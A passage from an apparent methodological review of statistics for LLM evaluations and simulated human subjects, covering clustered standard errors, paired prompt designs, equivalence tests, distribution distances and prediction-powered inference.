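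Miller's own clusters were groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

Clustered standard errors suit a researcher who wants to estimate one average or one effect. They don't estimate how much of the variation comes from prompts, so they don't help much in planning the next study.

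The bootstrap can also account for the grouping if it draws whole prompts, each with all 50 of its runs. Drawing single runs from the pool of 1,000 would give the naive 0.023 again. When all prompts have equally many runs, this *cluster bootstrap* gives the same standard error as Miller's formula, apart from a little simulation noise. It is most useful for quantities whose standard error has no simple formula, such as a median or a distance between two distributions. When clusters are few, Lin recommends it as a check on another method, not as the default.

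### Too few prompts or models

All of these methods estimate the variation between prompts from the prompts in the study, so they can't estimate it from a single prompt. Averaging by prompt then leaves only one number, and the mixed-effects model can't separate the prompt's effect from the overall mean. The clustered formula and the cluster bootstrap are more dangerous because they both return a standard error of exactly zero.

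Researchers can calculate the estimate from a handful of prompts, but it will be unreliable. The table assumes that the prompts' true averages follow a bell curve and that each prompt has enough runs to make sampling noise negligible.

| Prompts | Likely range of the true standard deviation between prompts, relative to the estimate | How often a "95%" interval of ±1.96 clustered standard errors contains the true mean | Correct multiplier in place of 1.96 |
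|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 times | 75% | 4.30 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 times | 85% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 times | 90% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 times | 93% | 2.09 |
| 50 | 0.8 to 1.2 times | 94% | 2.01 |

A researcher who uses three prompts would therefore find a nonexistent effect about a quarter of the time. Averaging the runs and using the multiplier in the last column corrects the interval, but three prompts still provide little information. If the standard deviation between prompts is 0.6, the interval would typically be about ±1.5, which covers most of a five-point scale.

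Published rules of thumb for the number of clusters needed vary. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 for clustered standard errors, and notes that with 11 to 20 models, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate actually has a rate of 8–12%. Lin warns about using ordinary clustered standard errors with fewer than roughly 20 clusters and recommends bias-corrected versions. Lin also advises treating results from fewer than five models as a description of those models only.

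Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated small evaluations and warns against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to formulas like Miller's when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. One reason is that real scores often don't follow a bell curve. If a model answers "yes" to all 30 prompts, the estimated standard error is zero, although the 31st prompt might well produce "no".

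Researchers can't find more models as easily as they can write more prompts. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, estimated the variance between three models at 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore suggests treating the models as fixed in such cases, which restricts the conclusion to the models tested.

### Using the same prompts in every condition

Most experiments compare conditions, and running every prompt in both conditions can remove much of the variation between prompts without adding runs. In the notation above, and ignoring differences between items, the true average for prompt $j$ is $\beta_0 + v_j$ in the control condition and $\beta_0 + \beta_1 + v_j + t_j$ in the treatment condition. Subtracting the first from the second leaves $\beta_1 + t_j$, so the prompt's general tendency to produce high or low answers, $v_j$, cancels out. The remaining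 variation between prompts comes from $t_j$, the *interaction* between prompt and condition, which is how much more or less the treatment changes the answers under this prompt than under others.

With $k$ prompts and $n$ runs of each prompt in each condition, the standard error of the average effect is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_t^2 + 2\sigma_w^2/n}{k}}$$

Suppose again that prompt averages have a standard deviation of 0.6 in each condition, and that answers to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.4. Suppose also that the treatment effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2. If both conditions use the same 20 prompts, with 50 runs of each prompt per condition, the paired standard error of the treatment effect is 0.048. With a different set of 20 prompts for each condition, it would be 0.19.

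Miller gives a version that needs only the two conditions' own standard errors and the correlation $r$ between their scores on the same prompts:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

The correlation across conditions was 0.99 for one measurement in Nadaf's study, and at that level pairing makes the standard error ten times smaller. Arawjo also prefers paired differences, because the conditions share noise from the items. If the prompts come in groups, such as five paraphrases of each scenario, the scenarios are the independent cases, so the researcher should apply the clustered formula to the differences.

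Pairing doesn't remove the interaction, so testing one prompt in two versions is still pseudoreplication, however many runs the researcher collects. Pairing also doesn't help if the analysis ignores it, for example by using a test for two separate groups of participants.

### Planning how to spend the calls

*Generalizability theory* is a way to plan a study using estimates of each source of variance. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for tests such as essays marked by several people. A small pilot, called a G-study, estimates the variances. A D-study then uses those estimates to calculate how precise various designs would be, without new data.

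With the standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.4, dividing 1,000 calls into 10 prompts with 100 runs each gives a standard error of about 0.19 for the model's average answer. Using 200 prompts with 5 runs each reduces it to about 0.044.

Good prompts take work, however, since someone has to write them and check that they all ask the same thing. If a new prompt costs $c_p$ and a call costs $c_r$, the most precise design for a given budget has about

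$$n = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_b}\sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_r}}$$

runs per prompt. If writing and checking a prompt costs as much as 100 calls, that is about seven runs. When prompts are nearly free, the formula suggests one run each, but a pilot needs at least two to separate the variation within prompts from the variation between them.

The same reasoning applies to detecting a difference between conditions, using Miller's sample-size formula. Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between two conditions, with paired prompts and the figures above.

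| Runs per prompt in each condition | Prompts needed | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 283 | 566 |
| 5 | 82 | 820 |
| 20 | 44 | 1,760 |
| Unlimited | 32 | Unlimited |

However many runs the researcher buys, 31 prompts would not be enough, because the effect itself varies between prompts.

Studies usually have more than two sources of variance. In Kishore's worked example, which uses artificial data, three models score 120 requests written by learners of English, with four wordings of the scoring instructions and five runs of each combination. Agreement between runs was 0.93 for a typical combination, which looks excellent. The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the requests, when both the wordings and the models count as sources of error.

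| Wordings × models × runs | Calls per request | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Varying both the wording and the model helped most because the largest source of error in these data was disagreement between models about which requests were better. Treating the three models as fixed raises the coefficient for the 12-call design from 0.93 to 0.98, but the scores then represent only what those three models produce. In a study of simulated subjects, personas would replace the requests, so differences between personas would be the signal and differences between wordings would be error.

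Scores can be wrong even when the coefficient is high. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into all three simulated models, and the usual checks of consistency and agreement with human raters did not detect it. It showed up only in a test of whether the gap between model and human scores grew with text length.

The main source of error differs from task to task, so each study needs its own pilot. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, by Solomon Messing, examined models that judge whether other models' replies are safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%, whereas Haase and colleagues found that wording accounted for 36% of the variance in originality. Using three judges and three wordings cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A full design with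 five wordings, three judges and eight repeats cut the standard error by another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

Messing also found that naive standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. Naive intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because the naive standard error shrinks towards zero while the error from having picked one judge and one wording stays the same size.

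Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for more runs because it moves variance from the runs to the prompts, where more runs can't reduce it. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering "true" is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. Lowering the temperature to 0 triples the variance between the questions' averages, from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller advises against lowering the temperature unless the researcher wants to study the model at that setting, and recommends reading the answer probabilities where possible.

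### Adding the human data

Suppose a researcher has measured the same effect in people and in a model. Let $E$ be the model's effect minus the human effect, in the original units of the scale. Cohen's $d$ is unsuitable because the model's smaller spread would inflate its effect. The two datasets are independent, so

$$\text{SE}_E = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{model}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{human}}^2}$$

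The unit of analysis has to be the person for the human data and the prompt for the model runs. With 100 people per condition and a standard deviation of 1, the human data contribute a standard error of 0.141. The paired design with 20 prompts contributes 0.048, and combining the two as the square root of the sum of squares gives 0.149. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the people, so more model runs would not noticeably reduce it.

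If a researcher runs two versions of a single prompt 1,000 times each and treats the runs as participants, the model's part of the standard error is 0.018 and the total is 0.143. But if the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the model's part is about 0.2 and the total about 0.25. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) gives a formula that divides the model's variance by the number of responses. This is correct for a conclusion about one exact prompt, but it understates the uncertainty of any broader conclusion.

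A researcher can also put all the data into one mixed-effects model, with a term for whether an answer came from a person or the language model and another for how the treatment effect differs between them. The second term estimates $E$. The mixed-effects model needs random effects for items that both groups answered, for participants in the human rows only, and for prompts in the language model rows only. It also needs a separate residual variance for each group, because a single one would average the large human variation with the small language model variation and make the standard errors for both groups wrong.

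Comparing average scores on a psychological scale also requires *measurement invariance*, meaning that the same score reflects the same level of the trait in humans and models. Lin requires evidence for this before anyone interprets a gap between human and model averages. Some research Lin cites found that models' answers to personality questionnaires depended more on whether agreeing with a statement raised or lowered the score than on what the statement said. A model and a person who both average 3.8 on such a questionnaire may therefore not have the same level of the trait.

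### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

In a small study, an ordinary significance test will nearly always find no significant difference between the model and people, because with few participants only very large differences are significant. Such a result is therefore weak evidence that $E$ is close to zero, though a researcher who wants to use simulated subjects may be tempted to report that the model and people "did not differ".

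An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that two groups differ by enough to matter, and looks for evidence against it. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice. If the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin, the researcher concludes that the groups are equivalent. Statisticians call this "two one-sided tests" because it checks separately that the difference is not too far above zero and not too far below it. Each check has a 5% error rate, which is why the interval is 90% rather than 95%.

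*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared ratings of two models on a five-point scale, with an equivalence margin of 0.25. The difference was 0.115 with a standard error of 0.069, so the 90% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229 and the models passed the equivalence test. If the standard error had been 0.2, an ordinary test would still have found no significant difference, but the interval would have run from −0.21 to 0.44, so the data could not have ruled out a difference well beyond the margin.

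The conclusion depends heavily on the margin, so researchers should set it before they see the results and explain how they chose it. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators* suggests 0.05 for standardised effects, which is hard to meet. Even with no uncertainty on the model's side and an observed difference of zero, the human study would need about 2,200 people per condition for the interval to fit within the margin. For an 80% chance of passing when the true difference is zero, it would need about 6,900 per condition. A researcher with that many participants would have little need to simulate the same experiment.

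*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) instead sets the margin at a fraction, such as half, of the variability between human annotators. This ties the standard to a difference that researchers already tolerate, but the standard becomes lenient where annotators disagree a lot.

A wide margin can also let a useless simulation pass. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) recommends checking whether a simulation with no effect would meet the criterion. Suppose the human effect is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05, and the margin is 0.25. A model that did not respond to the treatment would have an $E$ of −0.10 and a 90% interval from −0.18 to −0.02, so it would pass the equivalence test. Passing is then not evidence that the model responds to the treatment as people do. Researchers can do this check before running the model because it needs only the human data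 and the margin.

### Comparing whole distributions

Two sets of answers can have the same average but be distributed differently. Suppose 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of people choose points 1 to 5 on a scale, and a model's runs split 0%, 10%, 80%, 10% and 0%. Both average 3, so comparing the means shows no difference.

The *total variation distance* is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other, here 40%. The *Wasserstein distance*, or earth mover's distance, also accounts for how far each answer would have to move, here 0.6 scale points per answer on average. It suits ordered scales because a shift from 3 to 4 counts less than one from 3 to 5. For unordered answers, such as a choice of party, researchers often use the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how much a single answer reveals about which distribution it came from.

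These distances are hard to interpret alone because two samples of people also differ. If half of all people would answer "yes" to a question, two random groups of 50 will typically differ by about 8 percentage points. Researchers therefore split the human participants at random into halves, measure the distance between the halves, and repeat. This gives a *noise ceiling*, the closest match to expect from a sample of that size. The model's distance should be measured on samples of the same size as the halves, since small samples tend to differ more than large ones.

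For Cummins's questionnaire on whether people get what they deserve, the Wasserstein distance between the two halves of the human sample was 0.05, with a 95% range of 0.02 to 0.09. The simulated data were on average 0.19 from the human data, and most configurations fell between 0.04 and 0.36. For the other questionnaire, about gut feelings, the distance between the human halves was 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05), and the simulated distances mostly ran from 0.03 to 0.12. A few configurations were about as close to the human data as the human halves were to each other, but a researcher could identify them only with the human data.

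*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared a Qwen model with people in 18 subgroups of a housing experiment. The total variation distance averaged 0.561 between the model and people, and 0.098 between two matched human samples. In all 18 subgroups, the model was further from people on every measure than the human samples were from each other. Another model, OLMo, had subgroup averages that were off by only 0.40 points on average but had almost no correlation with the human ones ($r$ = −0.01). A model can have a small average error by giving every group a middling answer, so researchers should report the correlation as well.

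Correlations have a noise ceiling too. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) describes a standard correction:

$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\rho(m,h)}{\sqrt{\rho(m,m)\,\rho(h,h)}}$$

Here $\rho(m,h)$ is the correlation between the model's and the humans' answers, and $\rho(m,m)$ and $\rho(h,h)$ are the correlations between two halves of the model data and two halves of the human data. If these are 0.60, 0.98 and 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.68. The paper reports the uncorrected correlation, with the human split-half correlation beside it as the ceiling. This is easier to check, because dividing by a small and uncertain human correlation can make a poor match look good.

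Calculating the ceiling requires individual human answers, but many published studies release only averages. Wu and colleagues could calculate it for 179 of their 258 experiments, using 100 random splits of the participants in each.

### What to report

Lin and Kishore both provide reporting checklists. For a study that combines model runs with human data, the essentials are:

- the target of inference and the unit of analysis, and whether the researcher chose them before collecting data;
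- every prompt in full, how the researcher chose the wordings and checked that they were equivalent, and any that the researcher tried and dropped;
- the model's exact version, the dates of the queries, the temperature and other settings, and whether each subject was a run or a session;
- the numbers of prompts, runs per prompt, models and people, and the share of outputs that were unusable;
- the variance between and within prompts, or the intraclass correlation;
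- effects in the original units, with standard errors at the stated unit of analysis;
- any equivalence margin, the reason for it, and whether a simulation with no effect would also have passed;
- distances between model and human distributions, next to the distance between two halves of the human sample;
- the raw outputs and the analysis code.

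## When can simulated subjects support conclusions about people?

The standard error of a set of model runs, even when calculated correctly, does not measure how far the model's average is from the human average. More runs do not reduce that distance, and researchers need human data to measure it.

### Error that more runs cannot remove

The average of $n$ simulated answers differs from the human average partly because of sampling noise and partly because of *bias*, the gap between the model's long-run average and the human one. The *mean squared error*, which is the average squared distance from the human figure, combines the two:

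$$\text{MSE} = \text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{n}$$

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, illustrate the problem with a yes/no item to which 40% of people and 60% of model outputs answer yes. The bias is 0.2, and the variance of a single answer is 0.24 for both people and the model. The table gives the root mean squared error in percentage points.

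| Number of answers | Typical error, simulated subjects | Typical error, randomly chosen people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 15 |
| 100 | 21 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.5 |

A random sample of six people would also have a typical error of 20 points, so in this example even an unlimited number of runs is only as accurate as asking six people. Yet the simulated result looks more precise as runs are added. With 1,000 runs, the usual 95% interval is about 57% to 63%. In Huang and colleagues' illustration, the interval excluded the human figure by around 18 simulated answers.

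In an experiment, bias matters only if it differs between the conditions. A model that rates everything half a point too high still gives the right difference between two messages. But a model whose average error is zero can get a difference wrong. Suppose a model overestimates donations from one party's supporters by $1 and underestimates donations from the other party's supporters by $1. Its overall average is correct, but its gap between the parties is off by $2. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. A regression that used those labels had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

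### Matching people or correcting the model

Hullman and colleagues contrast two ways of dealing with bias. In what they call the heuristic approach, researchers try to make simulated and human answers interchangeable by adjusting the prompts, the temperature or the model's training until the simulation reproduces some known human results. They then use the model alone on related questions. In statistical calibration, researchers accept that the model is biased, collect some human answers to the question they are studying, and use them to correct the estimate.

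The heuristic approach assumes that a good match on one set of questions carries over to another. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, give two conditions that would justify this assumption. First, the model must not have seen the test questions in training, because recalling a result is not evidence that the model can predict a new one. Companies seldom publish the training data of their largest models, so in practice a researcher needs either a model with open training data or studies that appeared after the model's data ended. Second, replacing human answers with simulated ones must not change any average that the analysis depends on, such as the average for each group in a regression. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who could be confident of this would no longer need the simulation.

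Researchers can partly avoid the leakage problem by defining the full set of scenarios in advance, such as every version of a bargaining game with two to ten players and five possible budgets. They collect human answers for a random sample of the scenarios, choose the best prompt on one half of the sample, and measure its accuracy on the other half. This estimates the accuracy of the predictions across the whole set, even if the model has memorised some of it. However, accurate predictions can still give a biased estimate of an effect, as Egami and colleagues found.

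Calibration requires that the people who answer come from the same population as the cases that only the model answers, or that the researcher can reweight them to match. The model also must not have learned from the human answers used to correct it. Calibration requires no assumptions about how good the model is. Hullman and colleagues therefore consider it suitable for *confirmatory* research, which tests a hypothesis stated beforehand, and the heuristic approach suitable only for *exploratory* research, which looks for hypotheses worth testing. This seems right, because an exploratory mistake leads to a wasted follow-up study, while a confirmatory mistake becomes a published claim about people.

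### Prediction-powered inference, step by step

The best-known form of calibration is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. Suppose a researcher wants to know how strongly adults in one country agree with a policy, on a scale from 1 to 5. A random sample of 200 people has answered, and the researcher also has descriptions of 10,000 other people from the same population who have not.

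1. The model predicts an answer for each of the 10,000 people. The average prediction is 3.80.
2. The model predicts an answer for each of the 200 people who did answer. The average prediction is 3.90.
3. Those 200 people's real answers average 3.50, so the model's predictions for them are 0.40 too high.
4. The researcher subtracts this error from the first average, which gives 3.80 − 0.40 = 3.40.

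The same calculation can start from the human average: 3.50 − (3.90 − 3.80) = 3.40. The model's average prediction is 3.90 for the 200 respondents and 3.80 for the wider group. This suggests that the sample contains too many supporters by chance, so the estimate moves down by 0.10.

The result stays valid however poor the model is. If the model rated everyone one point higher, both averages of its predictions would rise by one and the difference between them would still be 0.10. Both groups are random samples from the same population, so over many repetitions that difference averages zero for any model, even one that produces random numbers. A bad model therefore adds noise to the human average but does not bias it.

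To limit the noise, a newer version of the method multiplies the adjustment by a weight, $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{people}} - \lambda\left(\bar{f}_{\text{same people}} - \bar{f}_{\text{others}}\right)$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average human answer and each $\bar{f}$ is an average of predictions. With $\lambda = 0$ the researcher ignores the model, and with $\lambda = 1$ the formula gives the four steps above. The data determine the weight that makes the estimate most precise. If $r$ is the correlation between people's real answers and the model's predictions for them, $n$ the number of people who answered and $N$ the number of additional predictions, then with the best weight the effective sample size is

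$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - r^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}}$$

The next table applies this to the example, assuming that the predictions have half the standard deviation of the human answers.

| Correlation between predictions and answers | Worth in people, $\lambda = 1$ | Worth in people, best $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 159 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 190 | 208 |
| 0.35 | 221 | 227 |
| 0.5 | 265 | 265 |
| 0.8 | 440 | 537 |

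With a useless model and the full correction, 200 respondents give only as much precision as 159 would alone. With the same model and the best weight, the effective sample size stays at 200, though this guarantee is only approximate when the weight is estimated from a small sample. Even with unlimited predictions, $n_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $n/(1-r^2)$, so the size of the human sample still limits the precision.

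The correlation in the formula is across individuals, so if every simulated subject comes from one prompt with no description of a person, the predictions can't be correlated with people's answers, and ten thousand runs add nothing. In an experiment that tests every condition on people, the method also makes no use of the model's estimate of the average effect, even if it is exactly right, because the correction subtracts it again. A model helps if it can predict which people will answer high and which low. Averaging several runs of each persona may also help, because it reduces sampling noise in the predictions.

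### How much people have gained from it

In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) use the method to plan studies. They treat human answers as the gold standard and model predictions as "potentially informative observations", and calculate how many of each to buy with a given budget. Suppose a researcher has $1,000, a human answer costs $5 and a prediction costs one cent (invented prices). The money would pay for 200 people and no predictions. If the correlation between predictions and human answers is 0.35, 196 people and about 2,000 predictions give roughly the precision of 220 people. If it is 0.1, the predictions are not worth buying.

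In their own test, Broska and colleagues added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. According to Hullman and colleagues, this raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human answers as the ground truth in two large surveys and found gains of up to 14%. In the blog post *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman describes the gains in published demonstrations as "only up to about 15%", even when the simulated sample is far larger than the human one.

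By the formula above, a 15% gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36. This low correlation is consistent with what Ahn and colleagues found about individuals. Given a full record of someone's earlier answers, GPT-4.1 explained 4.4% of the variation around each question's average, which would increase the effective sample size by about 5%. In their repeated survey, 61% of that variation was stable over time, so even a model that predicted all of the stable part would make each respondent equivalent to only about 2.6 respondents.

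Whether a 15% gain is worthwhile depends on costs. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) estimates that human answers cost several dollars each, so the extra 1,275 respondents in the moral dilemma study would cost thousands of dollars. At the prices Liu and colleagues paid, 100,000 short model queries cost between about $3 and $160, which is a bargain for a large survey. For a study with 100 participants, the gain is equivalent to 15 more people and requires a more complicated analysis that reviewers may not know.

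The newest test of simulated subjects found almost no gain from adding them to human data. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o in place of participants in three experiments on foreign-policy judgment, such as whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost. They had the full human results, so they hid most of them and measured how well each method recovered the effects. The model alone had an average error of 0.224. With a quarter of the human answers, the error was 0.086 from those answers alone, 0.085 with prediction-powered inference and the best weight, and 0.100 with the full correction. The estimated weights on the model's answers were only about 0.11, so those answers had little influence on the estimates.

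Zhu and colleagues also tested human samples that overrepresented certain kinds of people, to see whether predictions for the missing people could correct the estimates. The adjustment moved the estimate in the right direction in 53.9% of 120,000 draws and reduced the error in 40.7%. On average, it made the estimates worse in every combination of experiment and sample size. The method's guarantee did not apply because these draws violated the assumption that both groups come from the same population.

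Some refinements of the basic method make better use of $r$ without raising it. Van Loon and Kanopka, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026), derive estimators that stay unbiased even in small experiments and can use a separate weight for each condition. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses past surveys to predict which questions a model will get wrong in ways that are hard to correct, so researchers can assign more respondents to those questions.

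Hullman and colleagues caution that a researcher with enough human answers to estimate the model's bias reliably may already have enough to answer the research question without the model.

### How many people is a model worth?

Several researchers have tried to express a model's accuracy as an equivalent number of people. Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, had GPT-4 rate English words and compared its ratings with published averages from earlier groups of raters. Trott then recruited new raters and found how many it took for their average ratings to track the published averages better than GPT-4's did.

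| What the raters judged | Items | People needed to beat GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a word has related meanings in two sentences | 672 | 2 |
| How concrete a word's meaning is | 871 | 3 |
| How much a word's form resembles its meaning | 800 | 5 to 8 |
| How positive or negative a word is | 871 | 11 |

GPT-4 was therefore better than one typical rater and worse than a small group. The measure is a rank correlation, so it depends only on the order of the words and doesn't detect ratings that are all too high or too low. The order may be enough for someone choosing positive and negative words for an experiment. The results don't show how much people disagree, since GPT-4 gave one rating per word at temperature 0.

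Trott also combined human and GPT-4 ratings, either by averaging GPT-4's rating with the human average or by adding GPT-4 as one more rater. Both methods did better than human ratings alone when there were few raters. The first, which gives GPT-4 half the weight, lost its advantage beyond about six people for concreteness and four for relatedness. This is expected from the formula for mean squared error, because noise in the human average shrinks as raters are added, while half of GPT-4's bias remains. Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem by estimating the bias and subtracting it.

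Huang and colleagues use people's answers to decide how many simulated answers to use. For each question that people have already answered, they calculate an interval from the first $k$ simulated answers, then count how often these intervals miss the human average. They pick the largest $k$ at which misses are still rare and use it for new questions of the same sort. To interpret $k$, they imagine that the model contains a few real people and sends each query to one of them at random. Asking more often only repeats the same people's answers, so the chosen $k$, corrected for how much the method widens the intervals, estimates the number of people in the model. In tests on 385 opinion questions and 412 school mathematics questions, the intervals missed about as often as intended or less. The guarantee is an average over similar questions, so it offers little protection on a question unlike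 the earlier ones.

*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) uses a third measure, the smallest amount of human training data with which an ordinary prediction algorithm can match the model. The three measures are not comparable, and a model equivalent to eleven raters on one task may be equivalent to two on another.

### A protocol for replacing people

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* argues that a well-calibrated model can replace participants when only average answers matter. Under its theory, the error cannot fall below the squared bias, however large the sample. The paper therefore sets out a procedure for measuring the bias, with rules for when to abandon the substitution.

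The researcher collects at least 500 pairs of human and simulated answers, with at least 50 for each condition, and has people check that the prompts convey the intended conditions. The researcher should stop if the bias is at least as large as the smallest effect of interest, if the model's answers have more than ten times the variance of human answers, or if more than 5% of prompts are misread. The proposal also rules out simulated subjects for interviews and other qualitative research, experiments unlike anything in the training data, safety-critical decisions, and questions about why people behave as they do.

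Most of the field has no stopping rules, so these are an advance, but they are too lenient. They use the bias averaged over the conditions. If the model is 0.3 points too high in one condition and 0.3 too low in the other, the average bias is zero and the study passes, although the effect is off by 0.6. Plotting the bias for each condition, as the proposal recommends, would reveal this. The limit on variance catches answers that vary too much, but usually they vary too little. A model with 38% of the human spread, like Gemini 3.1 Pro in the study by Wu and colleagues, has a variance ratio of 0.14 and passes easily.

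The protocol's savings in human participants are also doubtful. In one worked example, a marketing study needs 85 people for each of two product descriptions. The protocol replaces them with 113 simulated answers per description, after collecting 500 human answers for calibration. It then also requires the original 170 people, to test whether the two results are equivalent. A researcher would need fewer people only by reusing the calibration for many later studies, which means assuming, as the heuristic approach does, that the bias stays the same from one study to the next.

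### Simulating first and testing on people afterwards

Simulated subjects are easier to justify at the start of a project. A researcher with a hundred ideas for an intervention can't test them all on people, so a cheap but fallible way of choosing ten is useful, provided that the researcher then tests those ten with new human data. Hullman and colleagues call this "simulate-then-validate". Simulation can also find confusing instructions before a study recruits participants, or identify published findings that look fragile enough to be worth replicating.

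The fair comparison for simulations is a small human pilot, which is also unreliable. If the true effect is $d = 0.2$, a pilot with 20 people per group gets the direction wrong about a quarter of the time. Simulations got it wrong for roughly one published effect in five. Unlike a simulation, though, a pilot would make fewer mistakes with a larger sample. Simulations probably also do worst on small effects. Hullman and colleagues describe a set of simulated social situations in which the model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it missed were among the smaller ones.

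Ranking ideas by predicted effect and testing the top few is a more promising way to screen them than keeping every idea with a significant simulated effect. Suppose 10 of the 100 ideas would work. If GPT-4 reproduced real effects and produced spurious ones at the rates found in Cui and colleagues' replications, keeping every idea with a significant simulated effect would leave about 8 that work and 64 that don't. The share of good ideas would rise only from 10% to 11%. Ranking is more promising because GPT-4's predictions put the effects in real survey experiments in roughly the right order. Hullman and colleagues expect the rankings to be coarser than they look, and suggest that laboratories report how they used simulations along with the final human results, so that others can work out how much coarser they are.

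Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend simulations for choosing which treatments to test. Simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons in which participants discussed the decision in groups. The simulations did not help identify who responds to a treatment. Of 108 checks on whether an effect depended on a personal characteristic, 91 agreed with the human data, but in all 91 neither dataset had a significant result. The human data had six significant dependencies and the simulated data had eleven, with none in common.

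Researchers often propose using simulated participants to estimate sample sizes, and Stanford (2025), a news article on the subject, lists this among the possibilities. Without correction, this is a bad idea, because the models' inflated effects would lead to human studies that are far too small. Screening effects with simulations creates a less visible problem. Effects that a model fails to predict are never tested on people, so a field that relied on simulations would gradually stop looking for them.

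Hullman suggests using simulated data to test an analysis plan, which avoids most of these problems because the data do not have to resemble data from people. A researcher can describe several possible outcomes to a model, such as a small effect with a wide spread or a treatment that helps half the participants and harms the rest, and have it generate a dataset for each. The researcher can then run the planned analysis on these datasets to check, before recruiting anyone, whether it can tell the outcomes apart.
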